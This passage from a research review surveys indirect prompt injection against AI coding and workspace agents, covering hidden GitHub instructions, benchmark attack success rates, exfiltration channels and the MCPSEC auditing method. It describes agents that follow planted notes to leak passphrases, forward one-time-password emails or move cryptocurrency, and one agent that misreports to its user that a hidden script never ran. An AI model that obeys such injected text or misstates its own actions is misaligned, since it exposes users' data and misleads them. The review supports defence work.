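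The products are widely used. A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. The search doesn't show how many of these workflows start without approval.

### Instructions that people have hidden on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) is the largest study of what people post. Nakibly and Babo work at Radware, a security company, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives, and checked whether it addressed an AI.

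They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in all. An archive of public GitHub activity supplied another 48 million items, including comments and material going back to August 2025. They narrowed these down in stages:

1. A detector found hidden text in 4.9 million items, after removing the markers that common tools leave.
2. One language model flagged 34,448 of these, and a stronger model kept 13,141.
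3. A comparison with the projects' own templates removed 7,890. GitHub copies a template into each new issue or pull request, so its hidden notes appear to come from the person who filled it in.
4. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 and accepted 2,281 as text meant for an AI.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
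| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking another party's agent | 43 | 2% |

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of them were. It also found 11 attacks among the items the model had labelled as something else. Relying on the model's labels alone would have made hostile text look more than twenty times as common.

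The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, but they weren't spread evenly. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and the repository for Google's Gemini command-line tool received four between March and August 2026. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's workflow files first. The average across GitHub is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project with a public AI workflow.

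Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue. The other sixteen tried to make the agent do an unrelated task. Eleven of those came from one account, which posted the same bait in its own repositories to make visiting agents promote its projects.

Another of the sixteen involved a Discord game bot that turns players' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then implements. One request contained a secret reward for the player who made it. That player could write to the agent without using GitHub because the bot posted the request as an issue.

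Owners' accounts posted 13 of the attacks, including the 11 bait issues. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one from an account that no longer exists. Among attacks posted from accounts that still exist, the median account age at posting was 2.8 years. Some of the people who posted attacks may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo count these six attacks anyway, because such services can receive real secrets.

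The study provides good evidence about strangers on public repositories but almost none about colleagues, because it doesn't cover private repositories or services such as Slack and Notion. The people who can write there are mostly guests and employees, and a hostile one would have different opportunities from a stranger on a public repository.

The count is also a minimum because it includes only hidden text. It would have excluded the issue in the GitHub MCP case, which Chang and colleagues classify as visible. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in comments, but their coverage of comments was limited. In August 2026, the archive held only about 2% of the issues that their own collection recorded.

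To test whether the attacks could work, five models each received all 43 while acting as the type of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were simulated, and each model answered once per attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, fully or partly followed the attacker's instructions in 8 of the 43 cases. The other four never did, although Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases, which stopped both the attack and the user's task. Projects often use a small, fast model to sort every new issue, so the type of model most susceptible to these attacks may also read the most text from strangers.

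Few projects removed the text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Among the projects attacked by outsiders, only one had deleted the item.

Hidden text for AI agents is becoming more common, mainly because more projects have used hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Findings rose from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. The number of attacks fell from 15 in June to 4 in September, with 5 in July and 8 in August.

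The coordination notes could become a problem, because anyone who can comment can write one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes recording that something was approved, that it was ready to merge or that a check was skipped. They didn't test whether the agents that read these notes check who wrote them, and they saw no attacker copy the format of a project's real notes.

On the open web, site operators usually write the injected instructions, and they address them to visiting agents. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 12,075 injected instructions in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. On GitHub, by contrast, outsiders write instructions for the agents that a project runs for itself.

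### Confirmed harm

The clearest case of damage outside a demonstration involves Cline, which makes a coding agent. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, a registry developers use to install software. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's own account of the incident as an example of prompt injection combined with cache poisoning and credential theft. In cache poisoning, an attacker tampers with stored files that a later job will reuse, and that job may hold credentials that the earlier one lacked. The injected text therefore gave the attacker only initial access, and reaching the people who install Cline required weaknesses elsewhere in the release process.

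The other cases above are demonstrations, except for the hostile items in Nakibly and Babo's collection. Those are real attempts, but the study doesn't show whether any live agent obeyed them. The small number of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed, because a leak that uses a valid token and a permitted action may leave nothing unusual in the service's logs.

The table covers the cases in which private data or credentials could leave.

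| Case | Who could write, and where | What the agent could reach | Where data could leave | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | A workspace member, in a public channel | Messages the victim could read | A link the victim had to click | Called the search behaviour intended, then released a patch | Demonstration |
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Anyone with a GitHub account, in an issue | The user's private repositories | A public pull request | GitHub later added Lockdown mode and default sanitisation | Demonstration |
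| Notion, September 2025 and January 2026 | Anyone whose file a user adds | The user's pages | Web search, or displaying a changed page | Closed the January report as "not applicable" | Demonstrations |
| Cline, February 2026 | An outsider, in text that triggers a GitHub workflow | Credentials, after further steps | An unauthorised release on npm | Published an account of the incident | Real attack |
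| RoguePilot, February 2026 | Anyone who could open an issue | The token in the developer's environment | A request to an outside address | Microsoft fixed it | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Anyone who could open an issue or pull request | Credentials on the runner | Comments and code pushes | Anthropic rated it critical; Google and GitHub paid bounties | Demonstration |
| GitLost, July 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account, in an issue | Private repositories in the organisation | A public comment | GitHub had not added the proposed warning when The Next Web reported | Demonstration |

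## Why do agents act on text another user wrote, and how often?

To be useful in a shared workspace, an agent has to act on some text that other people wrote. If Mira asks her agent to fix the failing export, and Priya has written in a ticket that exports stop at about 2 GB, the agent should start by testing a file of that size. Priya has influenced what Mira's agent does, as Mira wanted. An injected instruction reaches the model in the same way and can look just as relevant, so the agent has to judge which text should be allowed to change its behaviour, and how much.

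### Instructions and data share one context

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a developer can fix a database command in advance and leave slots for the values, and the database won't run anything a user types into a slot. A language model has no equivalent, because the role attached to each message is just one more input. Training can teach the model to give tool output less weight, but no separate mechanism stops it from acting on a sentence in that output.

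The roles do have some effect. In the simulated services that Chen and colleagues built, attacks through tool descriptions and skills (files of instructions an agent loads for a particular type of task) succeeded more often than attacks through messages and documents. They suggest that agents treat messages and documents as more external. The success of attacks through configuration files in Isbarov and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. But even the most resistant agent that Chen and colleagues tested carried out about a quarter of the attacks, which the researchers had already refined against another agent. Communication services, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, were also more susceptible than payment and shopping services.

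Tool results also often omit an author's position, as in the ticket example. A colleague of Mira's would know that Tomas has no authority over customer data. Her agent can judge his authority only from his username and the tone of his comment, and anyone can write in an official tone.

Better author labels would help only if the model also had a rule for what each author may ask. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious. After one person said time was running out, an agent handed over details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. These people addressed the agents openly, so missing author labels probably don't fully explain the result.

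### Workplace text resembles the task

In a financial model, a note about a filing step that someone has to complete before a review looks ordinary, unlike a message telling an AI to ignore its previous rules. Offices depend on procedural notes like this, and people usually follow them without checking whether the author had the authority to require the step.

In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such text. They took 15 tasks that bankers, lawyers and consultants had written for an earlier benchmark. Each task takes place in a simulated company with 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. They turned these tasks into 180 attack cases and ran each case once on each of 12 models.

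The attacker in this study is an insider or collaborator who can create files in shared folders. They can't read the protected information or use the victim's accounts, so they need the victim's agent to do it. In the simplest attacks, they plant a document, email, chat message or calendar entry that mixes plausible task content with an instruction. They know only three or four keywords from the victim's request, such as the name of a company and the type of analysis, which they could pick up in conversation at work.

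Other attacks use a text file that directs the agent to a malicious script, or a background program that changes files while the agent works. In the last 60 cases, the user asks the agent to run a helper script without knowing that the attacker controls it.

The researchers recorded whether the planted instruction reached the model's context, whether the attack succeeded and how well the agent did its assigned work. The table gives results for the planted documents and messages, for a general-purpose script that the user asked the agent to run, and for all attacks combined.

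| Model | Planted text reached the agent | Planted text succeeded | Requested script succeeded | All 180 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 0% | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 3% | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 37% | 67% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 43% | 73% | 47% |
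| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 27% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 17% | 100% | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 97% | 67% | 83% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87% | 27% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Average | 89% | 23% | 73% | 41% |

Agents usually read the planted text, and when they did, they followed its instructions about a quarter of the time on average. Newer models followed them much less often. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in half its runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 37%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none, even though the text reached it every time.

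The models with zeros may still be vulnerable. Each zero comes from 30 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%, and nobody reworded the planted text after a failure. The results are also a poor basis for ranking the developers, because the models ran with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna had it set to low, the other two GPT models to high, and both Claude models to the maximum.

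Agents that search a large workspace rely partly on file names. In a smaller test on two models, Yang and colleagues compared a new file named after the task with text inserted into a file that the agent had opened in an earlier run. The attack succeeded in 50% and 75% of runs with the new file, and in no more than 10% with the inserted text, partly because the agents came across the new file more often.

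#### Treating internal content as authority

Yang and colleagues describe one failure as "treating internal workspace content as authority". In one case, the user wanted a statistical analysis of power-cut data. A planted note made saving the project's passphrase to a shared folder look like part of the archiving procedure. GLM 5.3 Flash read the note, described the step as one of its requirements, saved the passphrase and completed the analysis with full marks. Gemini 3.7 Flash saved four copies of the passphrase. The user would have received a correct analysis and had no reason to look in the shared folder.

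Claude Opus 5 rejected a similar request for a passphrase in a chat message and identified it as an attempt to steal a credential. But in another run, it followed a note asking it to save its final answer in the shared folder. A passphrase is obviously sensitive, while saving finished work for colleagues looks helpful, even if the answer is a confidential valuation that some people with access to the folder shouldn't see.

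Yang and colleagues also compared attacks that sent information out by email, chat or web link with attacks that put it in a shared folder or calendar.

| Model | External leaks that succeeded | Internal leaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 of 14 | 12 of 16 |

DeepSeek refused to email the user's request to an outside address because of the risk of a leak. It did write a client code to the shared folder, reasoning that nothing would leave the company, but an attacker with access to the folder could still read the code there.

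These counts don't match the study's main results. DeepSeek's counts give a success rate of 53%, but the main table reports 27%. The internal and external attacks also asked for different information. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates may not be reliable.

In *ClawSafety* (2026), emailed requests to add an item to a document the agent was already writing tended to succeed, while requests for a new and unrelated action, such as forwarding a file of secrets, failed. An agent that watches for strange actions may therefore miss an ordinary action with the wrong content.

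### When the user gives other people a say

Suppose Mira asks her agent to "address the review comments" on her pull request. The comments contain instructions from other people, and Mira wants the agent to follow them. An agent that never followed instructions in data would have to refuse the job. In the AgentDyn benchmark, agents need helpful instructions from outside content to complete their tasks. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence of how hard it is to reject hostile instructions and keep the useful ones.

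Mira has given the commenters some authority, but she hasn't said how much. The agent might find these comments:

- One asks for a clearer variable name. This is clearly the sort of change that Mira meant.
- Another asks the agent to replace a library with a less well-known one. Reviewers do ask for such changes, but this one would bring a stranger's code into the product, and Mira would probably want to make that decision herself.
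- A third asks the agent to paste in the settings file from a private repository so that the reviewer can compare the two. It looks like part of a review. But Mira gave her reviewers a say over this code, which doesn't include deciding who can see the private repository.

All three comments are polite and relevant, but they differ in what would happen if the agent complied. The agent has to consider what Mira was trying to achieve and whether the effects would stay within the code she asked it to change. It also needs to know who wrote each comment, because Mira meant her reviewers, and anyone can comment on a public repository. If it can't tell, it has to ask her.

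In APEX-Harm, agents did worst when the user's own request pointed them to the attacker's material. The difference was clearest for GPT-6 Astra. The attack succeeded in 51 of the 60 cases where the user asked it to run a script. In the other 120 cases, the attacker's instructions reached the model 59 times and it followed none of them. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 36 of the 60 script cases and none of the other 120.

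These users had authorised the agent to run the script, so in a narrow sense it followed their instructions. But they wanted a calculation, and the scripts took actions such as forwarding an email containing a one-time password. In one run, the script stopped with an error message requesting the identifier of such an email, and Astra searched the user's mailbox and supplied it, so the attacker gained access to the user's mail through the user's permission to run a script.

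Attacks succeeded least often when the script was readable source code, which agents could inspect and reject. This only helped if they inspected it before running it. In one run, Sonnet 5 ran the script, read the code later and told the user that it hadn't executed the hidden part, even though the script had already forwarded the email.

A general permission to follow instructions in workspace files made less difference. In attacks where a background program changed files during the task, the average success rate was 25% with this permission and 20% without it.

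Some agents take instructions from several people by design. A team might add one to a Slack or Discord channel, where any member can ask it to set reminders or book travel. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such agents called cross-user poisoning. One member gives the agent what sounds like a general policy, and the agent later applies it while working for someone else. A defence that separates instructions from data doesn't address this, because the attacker's message is an instruction from a user. These agents lack a rule that limits each member's instructions to the work the agent does for that member.

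Patlan and colleagues carried out the attack on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, in their own Discord server. They got past Continua's safeguards against the attack, and Continua then added the attacker's link to another member's reminder. ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

An outsider can also misuse an agent without making it do anything forbidden. In Wang and colleagues' tests with sellers' product pages, the agent only made recommendations, and the user always made the final decision. Instructions on the product page still raised the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant. Wang and colleagues conclude that permission to publish content doesn't include authority to direct the reader's agent. The same would apply to a colleague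 who writes one of several proposals that a manager's agent will compare, although the study tested only simulated users and commercial products.

### What developers' rules assign to tool results

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In the 2025 versions, tool results have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

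Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Under it, Claude should act on instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user. If the user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but base its actions on what its principals want.

Both sets of rules allow a user to ask the agent to "address the review comments", but the model has to infer how much authority that request gives the comments. Neither set ranks the people whose text appears in a tool result, so a guest's comment and an administrator's policy page start with the same authority, even though most employees would treat them very differently.

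Developers train models to apply such rankings, usually with the "instruction hierarchy" method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model can miss an instruction, mistake its source, or notice a conflict but give priority to the wrong instruction. It can also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning and then produce an answer or tool call that contradicts it. The three reasoning models in that study failed in widely different ways, depending on the task and the length of the context.

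Models can also perform very differently after the same training. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested how well models performed a task when other instructions in the context contradicted it. After training, a Qwen model scored 70.7 and a Llama model scored 15.2. These are final scores, so some of the gap may have existed before the training.

Models also respond to social cues learned from human writing, which can conflict with formal ranks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to formal priority markers. A model may therefore give a message that sounds like it came from a department head more weight than tool output should get.

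Training has probably contributed to the low rates for planted text among the newest models in APEX-Harm, although the study doesn't separate the effect of training from other changes between models. Even a perfect ranking would only settle conflicts, by putting the user's instructions above a comment that contradicts them. It wouldn't help when a comment fills in something the user left open, because the two don't conflict.

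### When the request leaves a gap

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) built their attacks around such gaps, which they call "underspecified authorization". In one example, a user asks an agent to update a customer's account note in Salesforce and email a summary to the account owner. The user doesn't give the owner's address, but the attacker has planted a line in the existing note that appears to record a change in where such summaries should go. The agent sends the summary to the attacker's address and, by its own reasoning, has done what the user asked.

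The benchmark contains 215 of these scenarios across 24 simulated services, including Slack, Notion, GitHub, Jira and Google Drive. The attacks take one of three forms:

- The agent includes the attacker's link in its reply to the user. This accounts for 92 of the scenarios.
- The agent performs an authorised action, such as sending a message, but directs it to a recipient that the attacker chose.
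- The agent sends a message or makes a change in the right place, but includes content that the attacker supplied.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attack for each run and had up to five attempts, using feedback from earlier ones. It also judged the results. Dingeto and Leeney checked for bias by having GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 attempts. In 92.1% of these, the two models agreed on whether harm had occurred.

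| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| Three GPT-5.4 models | 63.7% to 72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models | 78.6% to 81.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate. The figures include partial successes, in which the agent did some of what the attacker wanted. All eight models are older than the ones in APEX-Harm, so the results don't show how current models would respond to these attacks.

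For each of the six OpenAI and Google models, the attacks succeeded in at least half of the ten Slack scenarios and at least two-thirds of the nine GitHub scenarios, the two services most relevant here. The highest rate for Intercom, a customer-service platform, was 38%. These rates are based on only a few scenarios per service.

#### Why the absolute rates are upper bounds

Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept the 648 in which an attack had worked at least partly against Claude Haiku 4.5. They then limited the number for each combination of service and attack type, which left 258, and 215 of these ran before a time limit ended the tests. A random sample of similar situations would produce lower rates, though some of the rejected scenarios were faulty, for example because they named tools that didn't exist.

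Dingeto and Leeney therefore put more weight on the order of the models than on the percentages. But the filter also affects the order, because it selected scenarios in which Haiku was known to fail. They attribute most of the 47-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku to differences in how the models were trained to behave as intended, but some of it must come from the selection. Sonnet's lead over the GPT and Gemini models is better evidence, since the researchers didn't select the scenarios based on those models' failures.

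Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can try more than once. In a test of 96 scenarios against Haiku, a single attempt succeeded in 55.2%. Repeating the same text up to three times raised this to 68.8%, because a model can respond differently to identical input. Letting the attacker revise the text after each failure raised it to 77.1%, but with only 96 scenarios, the gain over simple repetition could be due to chance. A co-tenant who can post several comments can also make several attempts, so testing each attack only once will understate the risk.

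Another test used 50 scenarios in which the agent read the attacker's text in one service and acted in another, such as reading a Slack thread and then writing to Notion. With up to three attempts, the attack succeeded against Haiku in 34 of the 50 scenarios (68%). A user who connects an agent to several services therefore can't assess the risk of each one separately, because someone who can write only in the least important service may be able to influence what the agent does in the most important one.

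#### What happens when the user sets limits

Two further types of attack almost never worked, with success rates between 0% and 2% across all eight models. In one, the attacker injected text to make the agent change an extra field during an authorised edit. In the other, the attacker tried to make the agent use an additional tool from the same service, for example to post a comment after reading an issue.

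The difference comes from what the users asked for. In Dingeto and Leeney's example of the first type, the user tells the agent to update only the description of a Jira issue and not to change its priority, status or any other field. The injected instruction to lower the priority directly contradicts this request. Models that fell for most of the other attacks handled this one correctly, which suggests that their training to rank sources works when instructions clearly conflict.

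The 215 scenarios contain neither type of attack, and Dingeto and Leeney don't say how many runs the 0% to 2% figure is based on. They also didn't run the same attack with and without the user's limit, so they can't show how much of the resistance came from the limit and how much from the attack being easier to spot.

A limit also covers only what the user thought to rule out. In one successful attack, the user asked for a summary of the week's calendar and told the agent not to modify events or send email. The agent kept to both limits, but neither restricted what it could write in its reply, and its summary included the attacker's link as something the user needed to open.

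An explicit limit can also remove the flexibility the user wanted. Mira could tell her agent to change only the variable names reviewers had objected to, but she would have to read the comments first, and she may have asked the agent to deal with them because she didn't have time.

### Does a colleague's name make an agent more likely to comply?

Several studies suggest that agents trust text more when it appears to come from a colleague, but none isolates the effect of the author's name. If agents do trust such text more, an attacker inside the organisation would have an advantage over a stranger, and someone with a stolen account would have a greater one.

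In the most direct observation, from *ClawSafety*, emails asking an agent to disclose data succeeded most often when the sender was a team lead or direct manager. But the agent flagged explicit requests for passwords and keys no matter who sent them. It also compared suspicious claims with other sources and rejected a false setting that didn't match them. In a later version of the attack, all five sources it checked contained the same false value, and the agent accepted it. Cross-checking therefore gives little protection if one person can edit every source the agent checks.

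Attackers can also combine an apparent identity with other signs that a request is normal. In one test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), an email posing as a routine message about staff training failed. A second version matched the requested action more closely and implied that other managers had already complied, and the agent sent the reply. The study's successful attacks generally combined several cues, so it is unclear how much the sender's apparent identity contributed. The same is true of the attacks by Chen and colleagues that used forged confirmations from coworkers or an email thread suggesting that the user had already approved the action.

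*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared different planted texts in ten tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each task, the agent reads a record that someone else wrote, such as a friend's payment, and the texts were planted in the same place. Every model acted most often on the text written as an instruction from another person in the user's life or work. No model acted on AgentDojo's own attack, which claims to come from the user and addresses the model by name. An ordinary request from someone who belonged in the situation therefore worked better than a crude impersonation of the user. But the texts also differed in wording, so their apparent source may not explain the whole difference.

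*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) compared 60 pairs of exchanges between agents, in which one exchange of each pair included a cue that the sender had authority. The receiving agent made an unauthorised request in every exchange, so the cue could not have increased the rate. The test used only one model, Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than the models in most commercial agents.

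No published study appears to have settled whether an agent is more likely to follow a comment because of its author's position. A suitable test would place the same comment in the same ticket under the names of a stranger, a contractor and a manager. The comment would need to contain a request that the model sometimes follows and sometimes refuses. The test would also have to show the model each author's position in the organisation, which many tools leave out.

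## Why does simply asking a model miss these channels?

Before connecting an agent to GitHub or Slack, a cautious team might show a language model the server's list of tools and ask which ones could expose the agent to prompt injection. This is called direct prompting, and it doesn't require the model to trace who wrote each field a tool returns. It is unrelated to direct prompt injection, since nobody is attacking the model. The model only has to recognise that another user's text could reach an agent through the tool.

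The team may have only the tool's metadata to show the model. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official registry, or 16%, offered a remote address but neither a software package nor a link to source code. Metadata describes a tool's purpose and input but often omits what the tool returns, which is what matters for injection.

### One model, three ways of asking

To test whether metadata is enough, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 177 tools in their sample without any other information. They compared three methods:

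- **Single prompt.** The model gave its verdict on each tool in one response.
- **Self-revision.** The model received the same prompt, then a fixed message inviting it to revise its answer or stop. It could use a command line and files, but had no network access and couldn't see the server's code.
- **MCPSEC.** The researchers' own system divided the question into smaller ones and used ordinary code to connect the answers.

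The single prompt was more thorough than most people's would be. It included MCPSEC's description of the attacker and its four rating criteria, and asked for a concrete attack scenario. A team that just asks "are these tools safe?" gives the model much less help, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

### How MCPSEC traces a field

MCPSEC has the model guess how a tool works before it judges the risk:

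1. **Infer the data sources.** The model reads the metadata for all the server's tools and lists the outside services and stores they evidently use. It then goes through the tools one by one and adds sources that are plausible but unstated, such as a cache, even on weak evidence. Another pass merges the duplicates.
2. **Profile each tool.** The model predicts which way data moves, whether an attacker could control any of it, and how the tool changes it before returning a result.
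3. **Assemble and check the flows.** Ordinary code joins these predictions into paths from a source to the tool's output. It checks that each path really does connect a source an attacker controls to that output.
4. **Rate each flow.** The model rates every path on four criteria and writes an attack scenario for each one it considers vulnerable. MCPSEC flags a tool if it has at least one such path.

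| Criterion | Highest risk | Middle | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity: how much of the text survives | Returned word for word | None | Summarised or reduced |
| Attacker control: what someone needs in order to write there | No login | An account or role | Access to the victim's machine |
| Expressiveness: whether the output can hold an instruction | Free text | None | A hash, an identifier or a fixed option |
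| Sanitisation: what the server does to neutralise instructions | Nothing | Length limits | Escaping, filtering or redaction |

Each scenario describes who the attacker is, where they would write and how much of their text would reach the model. The researchers call such a scenario a "Theory-of-Concept", after the proof of concept, the working demonstration that security researchers usually produce. A Theory-of-Concept can't be run, but someone who later gets access to the server can check its assumptions. Analyzing a server cost $1.65 on average.

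### Judging a merge as a whole and by its fields

Suppose Mira's agent has a tool that merges a pull request, adding the proposed changes to the main code. The tool looks safe when judged as a whole, because Mira has permission to merge, GitHub carries out the action, and the tool's purpose is to change something rather than fetch text. In the experiment, the self-revising model dismissed merges as trusted platform interactions.

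The answer can change when the auditor considers what the tool might return:

| Possible field | Who determines it | Can it hold an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the merge succeeded | GitHub | No |
| Identifier of the resulting commit | GitHub | No |
| Title of the pull request | The person who opened it | Yes |

If the repository is public, that person could be anyone with a GitHub account. The title is free text, a tool would probably return it word for word, and the tool's description may not mention a filter. So Mira's agent could receive a stranger's instruction while carrying out an action she requested and was allowed to take.

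The same reasoning applies to a tool that retrieves a user's profile, which may return the biography.

Zhang and colleagues cite pull request titles and profile biographies as channels that their field-by-field analysis exposed, but they don't show the output of the tools involved. A merge tool could return only a confirmation and an identifier, and then the title would never reach the agent. Someone would have to read the code or run the tool to find out. MCPSEC treats the title as something the tool might return.

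### What each method found

The researchers tested the tools themselves and confirmed 95 of the 177 as vulnerable. This still means that an attacker's instruction could get through, not that a model obeyed it. Recall is the share of these 95 that a method found.

| Method | Confirmed tools found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 80 of 95 | 84.2% |
| Self-revision | 81 of 95 | 85.3% |
| MCPSEC | 94 of 95 | 98.9% |

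Direct prompting found about five in six of the vulnerable tools. But 12 of the self-revising model's 14 misses were in the seven workspace and collaboration servers, which supplied only 69 of the 177 tools. A team that connects an agent to Slack or GitHub can therefore expect direct prompting to do worse than its overall rate.

How much worse is unclear, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 95 vulnerable tools came from those seven servers. If all 69 workspace tools were vulnerable, they would make up 73% of the 95, and about 10 of the 14 misses would fall there even if misses were spread evenly. The concentration of misses may therefore partly reflect where the vulnerable tools were.

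Inviting the model to revise its answers hardly helped. It declined for 116 of the 177 tools and changed its verdict or any rating for only 15. It used the command line and files nine times across the whole experiment. The invitation didn't mention anything new to examine, such as the individual fields.

### Did MCPSEC just flag more tools?

MCPSEC flagged 143 tools, 45 more than the self-revising model's 98, and found 13 more confirmed tools. Some of the improvement in recall could come simply from flagging more tools, since a method that flagged every tool would have 100% recall but give the team no useful information.

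A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The self-revising model passed 79 tools, including the 14 vulnerable ones it missed. MCPSEC flagged 46 of those 79 and caught at least 13 of the 14, whereas flagging 46 at random would have caught about eight. MCPSEC therefore did better than chance, but a single prompt telling the model to flag anything doubtful might have too, and the researchers didn't test one.

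They reran MCPSEC with two other models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last column shows how many confirmed tools a random selection of the same size would contain on average.

| Method and model | Tools flagged, of 177 | Confirmed tools found, of 95 | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 53 |
| MCPSEC, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 77 |
| MCPSEC, Qwen | 154 | 95 | 83 |
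| MCPSEC, DeepSeek | 164 | 95 | 88 |

Both reruns achieved perfect recall, but DeepSeek did so by flagging 93% of the tools, so a team would still have to check almost all of them. On 125 tools that all three models rated, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human evaluators 83.8% of the time, DeepSeek 82.2% and Qwen 74.8%. The researchers didn't rerun the two simpler methods, so it is unknown whether direct prompting misses as much with other models.

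Nobody can calculate how many of MCPSEC's flags were false alarms, because the 82 unconfirmed tools aren't known to be safe. The researchers couldn't test some of them and couldn't rule out a vulnerability in others. At least 66% of the tools that MCPSEC flagged were vulnerable, compared with at least 83% of those that the self-revising model flagged.

The definition of an alarm can also change a result considerably. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own injection detector. Its false-positive rate was 11.70% if they counted requests it referred to a person, but 1.51% if they counted only those it blocked. A team that compares audit tools by recall alone could miss such a difference.

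### Is judging the whole tool the reason?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the self-revising model's misses to the way it assessed each operation as a whole and dismissed familiar platform actions, while MCPSEC traced the origin of individual fields. This would explain why the misses were concentrated in workspace services, where a fully authorised action can still return text written by a stranger.

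The paper didn't test this explanation separately. Unlike the single prompt, MCPSEC analyses fields, asks the model many more questions and tells it to keep weak possibilities. Any of these differences could have produced some of the extra finds. A direct test would add only one instruction to the single prompt, asking the model to list every field a tool might return and who could write it.

On the 97 tools that both methods flagged, the self-revising model was nearly as good as MCPSEC at judging what access an attacker would need. It agreed with the human evaluators about attacker control 89.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for MCPSEC. The model had more trouble predicting how much of the attacker's text would survive. Its agreement with the evaluators was 62.9% on payload fidelity and 66.0% on sanitisation, compared with 82.5% and 77.3% for MCPSEC.

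This comparison leaves out the tools that the self-revising model missed, where a failure to notice other authors would show up. It therefore doesn't refute the researchers' explanation, but it suggests that tracing fields helps with more than identifying who wrote them.

### How well the scenarios matched the code

A vulnerable tool that MCPSEC flags counts toward recall even if the attack scenario MCPSEC describes is wrong. Human evaluators therefore judged the scenarios for all 143 flagged tools, first from the metadata alone and then with the source code.

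| Judgement | Metadata only | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible outside source | 96.5% | 93.7% |
| Plausible attack scenario | 85.3% | 73.4% |

When the evaluators could see the code, they rated another 2.1% of the scenarios partly plausible and 24.5% implausible. These 38 scenarios, counted earlier, were not fully plausible mostly because the tool discarded or changed the text. Agreement about expressiveness fell from 86.7% to 62.9% once the evaluators could see what the tools returned. A careful human who saw only the metadata would face the same problem, because two tools with the same description can return very different things.

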